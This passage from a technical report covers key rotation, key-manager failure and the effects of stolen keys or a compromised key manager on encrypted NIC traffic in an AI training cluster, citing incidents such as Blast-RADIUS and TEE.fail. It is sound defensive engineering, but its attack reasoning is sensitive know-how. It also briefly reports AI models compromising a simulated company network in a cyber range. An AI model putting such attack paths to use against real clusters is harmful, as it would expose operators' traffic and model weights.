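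An explicit command to switch is safer than a scheduled time, because a NIC that misses the command continues under the old SDK, which all NICs still accept. With synchronised clocks, a scheduled time would make the NICs switch almost together without a separate command. But the key manager would have to cancel the switch if some NICs had not installed the new SDK, and the cancellation might not reach every NIC.

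NICs also need to request a new SDK early enough to avoid dropping packets. TSS has a warning threshold, at which a NIC should alert the SDME, and a fatal threshold, at which it must drop its outgoing packets. A NIC at full speed sends 1.7 billion packets in the 70 seconds before the last NIC switches, so the warning threshold must come at least that many packets before the fatal one. With a fatal threshold of 2²⁷ packets, a NIC at full speed would have to stop sending before the key manager finished the first round of deliveries, so a limit that strict requires automatic derivation.

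#### Delivering keys early and spreading the work

One of the two slots is normally empty, so the key manager can deliver the next SDK hours before the switch. This gives an operator time to repair faulty NICs first. But anyone who extracts the keys from a NIC during those hours gets the next SDK as well as the current one. Delivering the SDK an hour ahead leaves enough time for repairs and keeps that exposure short.

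Xia and colleagues consider a scheme for EESP with previous, current and next keys. Keeping three keys would let the next key arrive while receivers still accept the previous one. They advise operators to define the overlap between keys in advance and to have a procedure for nodes whose stored settings no longer match the epoch in the packets.

Smaller domains make rotations easier to spread out. If 64 jobs of 1,024 NICs each have their own SDK, the operator can rotate one every 22.5 minutes and finish the cluster in a day. Delivering the keys for each rotation takes 0.1 seconds, and a faulty firmware version would disrupt one job before the operator noticed and paused the remaining rotations. PSP device key rotations can be spread even more evenly, with one NIC rotating about every 1.3 seconds.

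### Waiting for late NICs or expelling them

With a strict barrier, no NIC sends under the new key until every member has installed it. With a time limit, the key manager starts the switch at the deadline and expels any members that have not installed the key.

| Situation | Strict barrier | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A NIC is slow | All members keep using the old key | The NIC loses contact if it misses the deadline |
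| A NIC has failed | The rotation waits until someone removes the NIC | The rotation continues at the deadline |
| The operator is evicting a suspect node | The node can read traffic until the last NIC is ready | The node loses access to new traffic soon after the deadline |

A barrier needs retries to work at this scale. With a 0.1% failure rate per attempt, all 1,024 NICs in a job would succeed on the first attempt only 36% of the time, and all 65,536 in the cluster would almost never do so.

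Expelling a healthy NIC from a training job forces the job to restart, because the other accelerators cannot finish a step without it. If the job saves its state every 30 minutes, it loses an average of 15 minutes of work. For 1,024 accelerators, that is 256 accelerator-hours, not counting the time the restart takes. Letting the NIC use the old key for another ten minutes wastes no computing time.

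For routine rotations, the key manager should therefore use a barrier with a late deadline that still falls well before the old key reaches a hard limit. If a NIC isn't ready near the deadline, the job can save its state before the scheduler replaces the node. For an eviction, the deadline should be only seconds away. A short deadline also suits servers that answer users' requests independently, because the other servers can take over an expelled server's work.

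### When the key manager fails

If installing, switching and removing are separate commands, a key manager can crash at any point without interrupting traffic:

| Stage at the time of the crash | State of the cluster | What the replacement key manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the new key | All NICs send under the old key | Sends the same new key to NICs that have not acknowledged it |
| Switching | NICs send under either key, and all accept both | Repeats the switch command |
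| Removing the old key | All NICs send under the new key | Repeats the removal command |

This works only if NICs wait for a command before they remove the old key. If each NIC removed it on a local timer, a key manager crash during the switch would cut off the NICs that had not yet switched. Evicting a suspect node may justify a timer, because a crash could otherwise leave that node with access indefinitely.

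The replacement also needs a record of the rotation. Before the first delivery, the key manager should save the wrapped new key, its AN, the list of members and the current stage to storage that survives the crash. Without this record, the replacement might generate a different key for the same AN, and NICs with different keys could not communicate once they switched. The damage could spread, because the Ultra Ethernet Consortium requires a NIC to drop all packets in a domain after too many have failed authentication. Two key managers in charge at once would cause the same fault. If rotations are numbered and node agents reject commands with an old number, a key manager that comes back cannot interfere.

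Going back to the old key is dangerous once any NIC has switched. TSS resets the epoch and packet counter when the AN changes, so a NIC that returned to the old SDK could repeat nonces. The key manager should complete the rotation or move every NIC to another fresh SDK. If it has to return to the old SDK, it must first set an epoch higher than any the NICs have used with that SDK.

MKA and IKEv2 depend less on a central service to replace traffic keys, because two devices that already share a CAK or an IKE session can do it without the key manager. PSP connections also survive an outage, as long as the NICs do not rotate their device keys a second time before the peers can exchange new traffic keys.

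#### Keeping an expiring key or stopping the job

A long outage may last beyond the old key's planned life. Whether the job should continue depends on why the key was due to expire:

- If the packet counter is about to run out, the NIC must stop sending.
- If the key has reached a cipher limit, continuing for a short time adds little risk. For example, going from 2³⁴·⁵ to 2³⁵·⁵ packets raises the attacker's advantage from 2⁻⁴² to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion.
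- If only a policy date has passed, the operator can extend it and record the exception.
- If someone may have stolen the key, the job should stop, because the thief could read or forge any further traffic they can reach.

If the operator sets the fatal threshold in TSS to the cipher limit, traffic stops when the key reaches that limit. At 2³⁴·⁵ packets, a NIC running at full speed would stop 16.6 minutes after the key's first use, even if the key manager was only minutes from recovery. With automatic derivation, the operator can set the threshold near the end of the 48-bit counter, which lasts 133 days at that speed. This is a strong reason to use automatic derivation for long jobs, since hardly any outage would then force the operator to choose between stopping traffic and exceeding the cipher limit.

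### Measuring a rotation

Google's 100-microsecond figure for PSP keys is a design goal, and Gao and colleagues' timings of Diffie-Hellman exchanges exclude the time to program a NIC. Neither is a measurement of how long thousands of NICs take to change keys together.

An operator can measure this by rotating keys during a test job that keeps the network busy, then comparing the slowest training steps with those from a run without a rotation. The test should include a late NIC and a key-manager crash, because the recovery steps don't run when every message arrives on time. TSS counters help explain any loss. One counts packets with an inactive AN, which suggest that a NIC installed a key too late or removed one too early. Another counts authentication failures, which suggest that two NICs have different keys, epochs or masks.

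## What an attacker gains from stolen keys or a compromised key manager

Packet limits and timely rotation protect traffic from people who don't have the keys. They do little against an attacker who takes over the key manager, for the following reasons:

1. AES-GCM is sound. Without the traffic key, nobody can feasibly decrypt a packet, provided that nonces never repeat.
2. Anyone who has the traffic key and a copy of the packet can decrypt it. The same key authenticates packets, so they can also forge new ones.
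3. The key manager can obtain the traffic keys in use, or issue new ones to any device.
4. An attacker who controls the key manager can therefore read and forge traffic without breaking the cipher.

### Where the argument fails

AES-GCM has withstood attacks, but a product can implement encryption so badly that an attacker needs no key, as happened with Cisco's CloudSec feature.

An attacker with stolen keys also needs access to the packets, through a tapped cable, a compromised switch or a NIC on the network. Seaman notes in a 2025 document for IEEE 802 that even someone with a stolen CAK needs help from inside to interfere with MKA, because switches don't forward frames sent to the addresses that MKA messages normally use. An attacker who controls the key manager can get access more easily, because the management network that connects it to the NICs often reaches the switches too, and many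 switches can copy traffic to a spare port.

The most important exception is a key manager that never has the traffic keys. With IKEv2, the NICs negotiate the keys with each other, and a PSP device key never leaves the chip, so an attacker who breaks into the key manager finds nothing there that decrypts recorded traffic. An SDME, an IKE-less controller and a system that installs pre-shared CAKs are not exceptions, because they all handle keys that decrypt traffic or unwrap the keys that do.

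An attacker who controls the enrolment service can enrol their own NIC by adding its serial number to the list of purchases, having the certificate authority sign its certificate, and permitting it to contact a job's NICs. Those NICs will then authenticate it and set up keys with it. Checking its firmware won't help if the NIC is genuine, because it will pass the check and still send decrypted data to the attacker's host.

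A training job sends nothing to a node it doesn't know about, so an extra NIC receives no data from the job. The attacker gains much more by replacing a failed node, because the replacement normally loads a saved copy of the failed node's part of the model. This swap requires control of the scheduler as well as the key manager.

An attacker who controls the CA could also issue certificates in the names of two existing NICs, place a device between them and pose as each to the other, which exposes future traffic between that pair. This is harder than using a stolen group key, which only requires listening to the traffic. The device has to be on the path during the handshake and then decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic at full speed, and load balancing makes it hard to stay on every path.

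Breaking into a company network can now be cheap. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra starting access.

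### What each stolen secret exposes

The table assumes that the thief can capture the relevant packets. "Earlier traffic" means traffic that the attacker recorded before the theft.

| Stolen secret | Traffic exposed | Earlier traffic | Later traffic | Forgery | What ends the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAK | One cable | Back to the SAK's first packet | Until the next SAK | On that cable | A new SAK |
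| Pre-shared CAK | One cable | Every SAK whose delivery the attacker recorded | Yes | On that cable | A new CAK at both ends |
| One edge switch's RADIUS secret | The cables to its 32 NICs | If the attacker also recorded the RADIUS messages | Yes | Yes, and the thief can admit a device | A new secret, then reauthentication of every NIC |
| A NIC's IKE private key | Sessions that the thief opens in that NIC's name | No | Yes | As that NIC | Revoking the certificate and closing those sessions |
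| A NIC's two PSP device keys | Everything sent to that NIC | Up to two days | Up to two days | To that NIC | Replacing both device keys |
| Group key (SDK) | The whole secure domain | Back to the SDK's first packet | Until the next SDK | As any member | A new SDK, sent under keys the thief lacks |
| KMS administrator credential | Every domain whose keys the KMS protects | If the attacker has copies of the wrapped keys | Yes | As any member | Revoking the credential and replacing every key it could reach |

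The PSP times assume that the NIC replaces its device key daily. No remedy in the last column protects packets that the attacker has already recorded.

Unless they only needed a small sample from many jobs, an attacker with one stolen SAK would learn more from a NIC's cable than from a cable between a pod and the core switches carrying the same volume of traffic. The NIC's cable carries everything one accelerator sends and receives over the scale-out network. In the example cluster, 1,024 cables connect each pod to the core switches. If load balancing is even, each carries about a thousandth of the traffic each NIC in the pod exchanges with other pods.

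An attacker who steals NIC A's IKE private key can impersonate A in a handshake with NIC B, but cannot intercept traffic between the two unnoticed, because A also authenticates B. The real NIC A stops receiving B's data, and the operator sees a broken connection.

In the KMS row, the attacker's gain depends on the administrator's permissions. Some administrators can change permissions on a root key but not use it, and an attacker with such an account could grant the missing permission. The attacker still can't extract the root key from the HSM, so revoking the account ends access to it. However, an attacker who has already decrypted a database key keeps it, and that key is enough to unwrap every NIC's wrapping key. A malicious administrator could also disable the root key, which would stop new jobs from starting once the key manager's cached copy of the database key expired.

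### Why a stolen CAK exposes recorded traffic

Suppose that an attacker taps a cable in January and records both the data and the MKA messages. In June they find the pre-shared CAK in an old configuration backup:

1. The recorded MKA messages contain the CAK's name, the CKN, unencrypted.
2. The attacker computes the wrapping key (KEK) from the CAK and the CKN. No temporary secret goes into this formula.
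3. They unwrap each SAK in the recorded messages.
4. They decrypt the January traffic.

The secret random value that goes into each SAK does not protect recorded traffic from an attacker who has the CAK, because the switch sends the finished SAK over the cable. Changing SAKs often does not protect it either. A busy 800 Gb/s link with 32-bit packet numbers goes through about 19,600 SAKs in 30 days, and one CAK unwraps them all. However, the attacker must have recorded the delivery of each SAK. If the recording missed one, the traffic encrypted with that SAK stays protected.

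MKA takes its root key as given and has no key exchange of its own, according to *Combining Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026). As a result, one stolen root key compromises the whole hierarchy, as Cho and Sergeev (2021) explain in *Post-quantum MACsec in Ethernet Networks*. The thief does not have to pass any other check, because possession of a CAK counts as proof of earlier authentication, according to Seaman (2022) in *802.1X CKNs and KMDs*.

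EAP-TLS authentication can prevent this, but RADIUS may undo the benefit. The NIC and the authentication server agree on the master session key (MSK) with forward secrecy, but the server then sends it to the switch encrypted with a RADIUS secret that may stay the same for years. Someone who recorded that message and later steals the secret can recover the MSK, compute the CAK from it and unwrap the SAKs. If the operator configured the same secret on all 2,048 edge switches, stealing it exposes the traffic on the cables of all 65,536 NICs.

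Sending RADIUS messages over TLS with temporary keys closes this gap. *Deprecating Insecure Practices in RADIUS* (DeKok, 2026), a draft from the IETF's RADIUS working group, recommends against RADIUS without TLS even on networks that operators believe are secure. An intruder on one critical system may be able to watch RADIUS traffic, and neither the switch nor the server would detect it.

### Why rotation does not remove an intruder

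Suppose an attacker has controlled the key manager for a month when the operator suspects a leak and replaces every SDK. The attacker copies the new SDKs before the key manager sends them out. In a single domain of 65,536 NICs, the attacker would have the new SDK about 6.6 seconds before the last NIC received it.

Rotation works against a thief who copied a key once and cannot copy the next one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in vehicle networks, supports this with a formal analysis of MACsec, which used the automated prover ProVerif to model MKA with a pre-shared CAK. MACsec kept messages secret and prevented forgery and replay against an outsider, but all three protections failed against an attacker who had the CAK. In the model, instantly removing the compromised member and giving the others a new CAK and new SAKs over a secure channel restored all three. The result covers only automotive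 configurations, and real revocation is never instant, but it shows that recovery depends on getting the new CAK to the remaining members and nobody else.

Rotation can also fail because the old key protects the new one. Weis (2006) described this problem in *Security considerations and proposal for MACsec key establishment*, before MKA became a standard. If the CAK protects or generates every traffic key and stays the same when a station leaves, that station can obtain all later traffic keys.

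Deriving each new key from the old one has the same weakness. *The KISS principle in Software-Defined Networking* (2017) considers an attacker who steals every shared secret from a key distribution authority. It suggests that both sides regularly replace each key with its hash and erase the original. This protects earlier traffic, because nobody can reverse the hash, but a thief who has the current key can compute the next one. TSS lets the SDME tell NICs to derive their next SDK instead of sending one, so after a suspected theft the SDME should send a fresh random SDK.

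To evict an intruder from the key manager, the operator has to work down from the top:

1. Disconnect the key manager, start a replacement on clean machines, and issue new administrator credentials.
2. Revoke every certificate that the CA signed during the intrusion, and compare the remaining certificates with the purchase records.
3. Create a new database key under a root key that the intruder cannot use.
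4. Have each NIC agree on a new wrapping key through a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange, authenticated with an identity key that the NIC generated itself.
5. Send new group keys under the new wrapping keys.

Replacing the group keys first would achieve nothing, because the intruder could unwrap the new ones with the old wrapping keys. At the rates assumed earlier, the automated steps take less than three minutes: 24 seconds to sign new certificates for the whole cluster, a little over two minutes to authenticate 65,536 NICs, and 6.6 seconds to deliver one SDK to them all. People need much longer to find out when the intrusion began, which determines how much past traffic they must treat as exposed.

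Jobs can keep running during the recovery, but the intruder may be able to read their traffic until their keys change. The operator should pause any job that handles valuable weights.

### Incidents and flaws

#### Cisco's CloudSec flaw

CloudSec encrypts traffic between data-centre sites in certain Nexus 9000 switches. NIST's *CVE-2023-20185 Detail* says that a fault in how the switches implemented the ciphers could let an attacker on the path break the encryption, then read or modify the traffic. Cisco classed the weakness as the use of insufficiently random values. HKCERT's *Cisco warns of bug that lets attackers break traffic encryption* reports that Cisco found the flaw in its own security tests. Cisco has said it will not release a fix, and CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Cisco Nexus 9000 Series Fabric Switches* (2023) adds that no workaround exists. Cisco advised customers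 to turn CloudSec off.

The equipment closely resembles a cluster's because data-centre switches encrypted the traffic in hardware, although that traffic ran between sites rather than between accelerators. No key manager could have helped, because the attacker did not need to steal a key. An operator who also encrypted in the NICs would have stayed protected while looking for a replacement.

#### Blast-RADIUS

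Blast-RADIUS lets an attacker on the path between a switch and its RADIUS server get past a login without knowing any password or secret. *RADIUS/UDP vulnerable to improved MD5 collision attack*, by Goldberg, Haller and colleagues, describes how they used weaknesses in the MD5 hash function to turn the server's rejection into an acceptance that the switch accepted as valid. The computation took under five minutes on about 2,000 ageing processor cores and four low-end GPUs. Most devices wait only 30 to 60 seconds for an answer by default, but more hardware would shorten the computation.

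The attack works against every RADIUS login method except those that use EAP, because RADIUS messages that carry EAP must include a stronger authentication code that blocks it. The demonstrated attack therefore doesn't work against the usual 802.1X login with EAP-TLS. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule out a variant against some EAP-TLS products, because the RADIUS specifications are unclear about what a switch should do if a response arrives with the EAP data removed.

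Even a successful variant should not give an attacker a working MACsec link. A forged acceptance cannot deliver an MSK that the attacker knows, so MKA would fail, and the link would stay down unless the operator allows unencrypted traffic.

Administrator logins are the greater danger to a cluster. Many operators use RADIUS with ordinary passwords to control who may configure a switch. An attacker who logs in as an administrator controls the switch, and with hop-by-hop encryption the switch handles plaintext. RADIUS over TLS prevents this. If old equipment cannot use TLS, the operator should require the stronger authentication code at both the switch and the server, because updating only the switches does not stop the attack.

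#### Readable keys in configurations

A switch can store a login password as a hash, but it needs the actual CAK to run MKA. Some devices only disguise such secrets. Cisco's "type 7" encoding, for example, uses a fixed key that has been public for decades, so anyone who sees the configuration can recover the secret. The US National Security Agency advises against type 7 in *Cisco Password Types: Best Practices* (2022).

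This case applies most directly to a cluster. Operators usually collect configuration backups in one place. If every link in the example cluster has a pre-shared CAK, its 5,120 switch configurations together contain all 196,608 keys. A backup server with readable keys is as valuable to a thief as the key manager, and usually has weaker protection. Switches should encrypt stored CAKs under a key that stays in the device, and backups should omit the CAKs.

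#### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

In 2023, attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after replacing them manually contributed to a major outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a validation fault let it work for organisations' accounts too. Microsoft had not established how the attackers obtained it. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs that Microsoft sold as a paid extra.

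The key was used to sign tokens, not to encrypt data, so its equivalent in a cluster is the CA's private key. A thief with the CA's key could create NIC identities that every other NIC would accept. The case also shows how an operator can leave a key in place for years because replacing it once caused an outage.

#### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from up-to-date servers by placing a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory. The attack works because the memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. With the stolen keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine appear to be a genuine confidential virtual machine. Extracting the keys requires physical access to the server and full control of its software.

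The attack targets server processors, so it does not directly threaten a NIC that keeps its identity key on the chip. It matters more for a key manager running in a confidential virtual machine, which still protects the keys from remote administrators but not from someone who can open the server. The operator should therefore keep key-manager servers in locked racks and release the database key only to machines at known locations.

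### Defences and what they cost

Smaller key scopes limit the loss from a stolen traffic key. Giving each 1,024-NIC job its own SDK, instead of using one for the whole cluster, reduces the exposure to a sixty-fourth and hardly delays the start of a job. Smaller key scopes don't limit the damage from a compromised key manager that holds all the keys, so each key manager should also control only part of the system. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* describes independent failure domains, which force an attacker to steal several credentials to move from one system or region to another. The example cluster could have eight key managers, each responsible for eight pods and 8,192 NICs. A job that crossed the boundary between two key managers' areas would need both to cooperate, so the scheduler should keep each job within one area where it can.

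Forward secrecy is the best protection for traffic that an attacker has already recorded. IKEv2 provides it for endpoint encryption with little overhead. For MACsec links to NICs, hourly EAP-TLS reauthentication, carried over RADIUS with TLS, gives each link a new CAK. A stolen CAK then exposes about an hour of earlier traffic instead of a month or more.

The 131,072 links between switches are harder to protect because they usually have pre-shared CAKs. Replacing all of these daily means changing one about every 0.7 seconds. Software can do this, but it has to deliver the new keys over a channel with forward secrecy and erase every copy of the old ones.

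Researchers have proposed stronger key exchanges for MACsec. Cho and Sergeev had two devices agree on each session key directly, which removes the root key but departs from the standard. *Versatile Quantum-Safe Hybrid Key Exchange and Its Application to MACsec* (Buruaga, Bugler and colleagues, 2025) keeps MKA unchanged and replaces only the login before it. Its protocol, VMuckle, combines several sources of key material, such as ML-KEM and quantum key distribution, and stays secure as long as one source and one authentication method do. VMuckle is not ready for a cluster. According to *Combining Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Key Distribution*, its security proof does not cover the hand-off to MKA, and it has been tested only as a Python prototype on a notebook computer.

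Under split administration, no single account can complete a dangerous action. Two people might have to approve a change to the enrolment list, a new permission on the root key or the use of its backup. Waiting for approval causes delays, which do the most harm during an outage at night, so the operator needs enough authorised people on call. People cannot approve routine key deliveries, because a cluster full of ten-minute jobs needs 109 a second. Software must check each delivery against the scheduler's records, and a different team should run the scheduler.

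Attested release complicates firmware updates and is not enough by itself. TEE.fail shows that an attestation key can leak, and a genuine NIC owned by an attacker passes the check even without a leaked key. The key manager should therefore also confirm that each NIC belongs in the job.

Audit logs help only if someone compares them. For a job of 1,024 NICs, the scheduler's list, the key manager's deliveries and the NICs' acknowledgements should match, and a 1,025th delivery should raise an alarm. Xia and colleagues also recommend that operators keep auditable records of epoch changes and of which devices may join two trust domains. At 109 deliveries a second, the log grows by about 9.4 million entries a day, which is only about 2 gigabytes at 200 bytes each. The log must be on a system that the key manager's administrators cannot change. It will not reveal an intruder who copies keys from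 the key manager's memory, because that intruder makes no unusual request.

Rehearsing revocation shortens the time between discovering a theft and ending the exposure. An operator can practise on one test job by declaring a NIC stolen, replacing the keys and measuring how long it takes until every other NIC rejects the old ones. The test uses some accelerator time and may break the job, but finding a fault this way is better than finding it during a real intrusion. Rehearsals also reveal equipment that cannot recover from a theft. *MACsec with Pre-shared Keys* (McIntosh, 2023) warns that a device with a fixed set of pre-installed keys becomes useless once its owner has invalidated all of them. Before buying NICs, an operator should ask which secrets it can replace without replacing the NIC itself.
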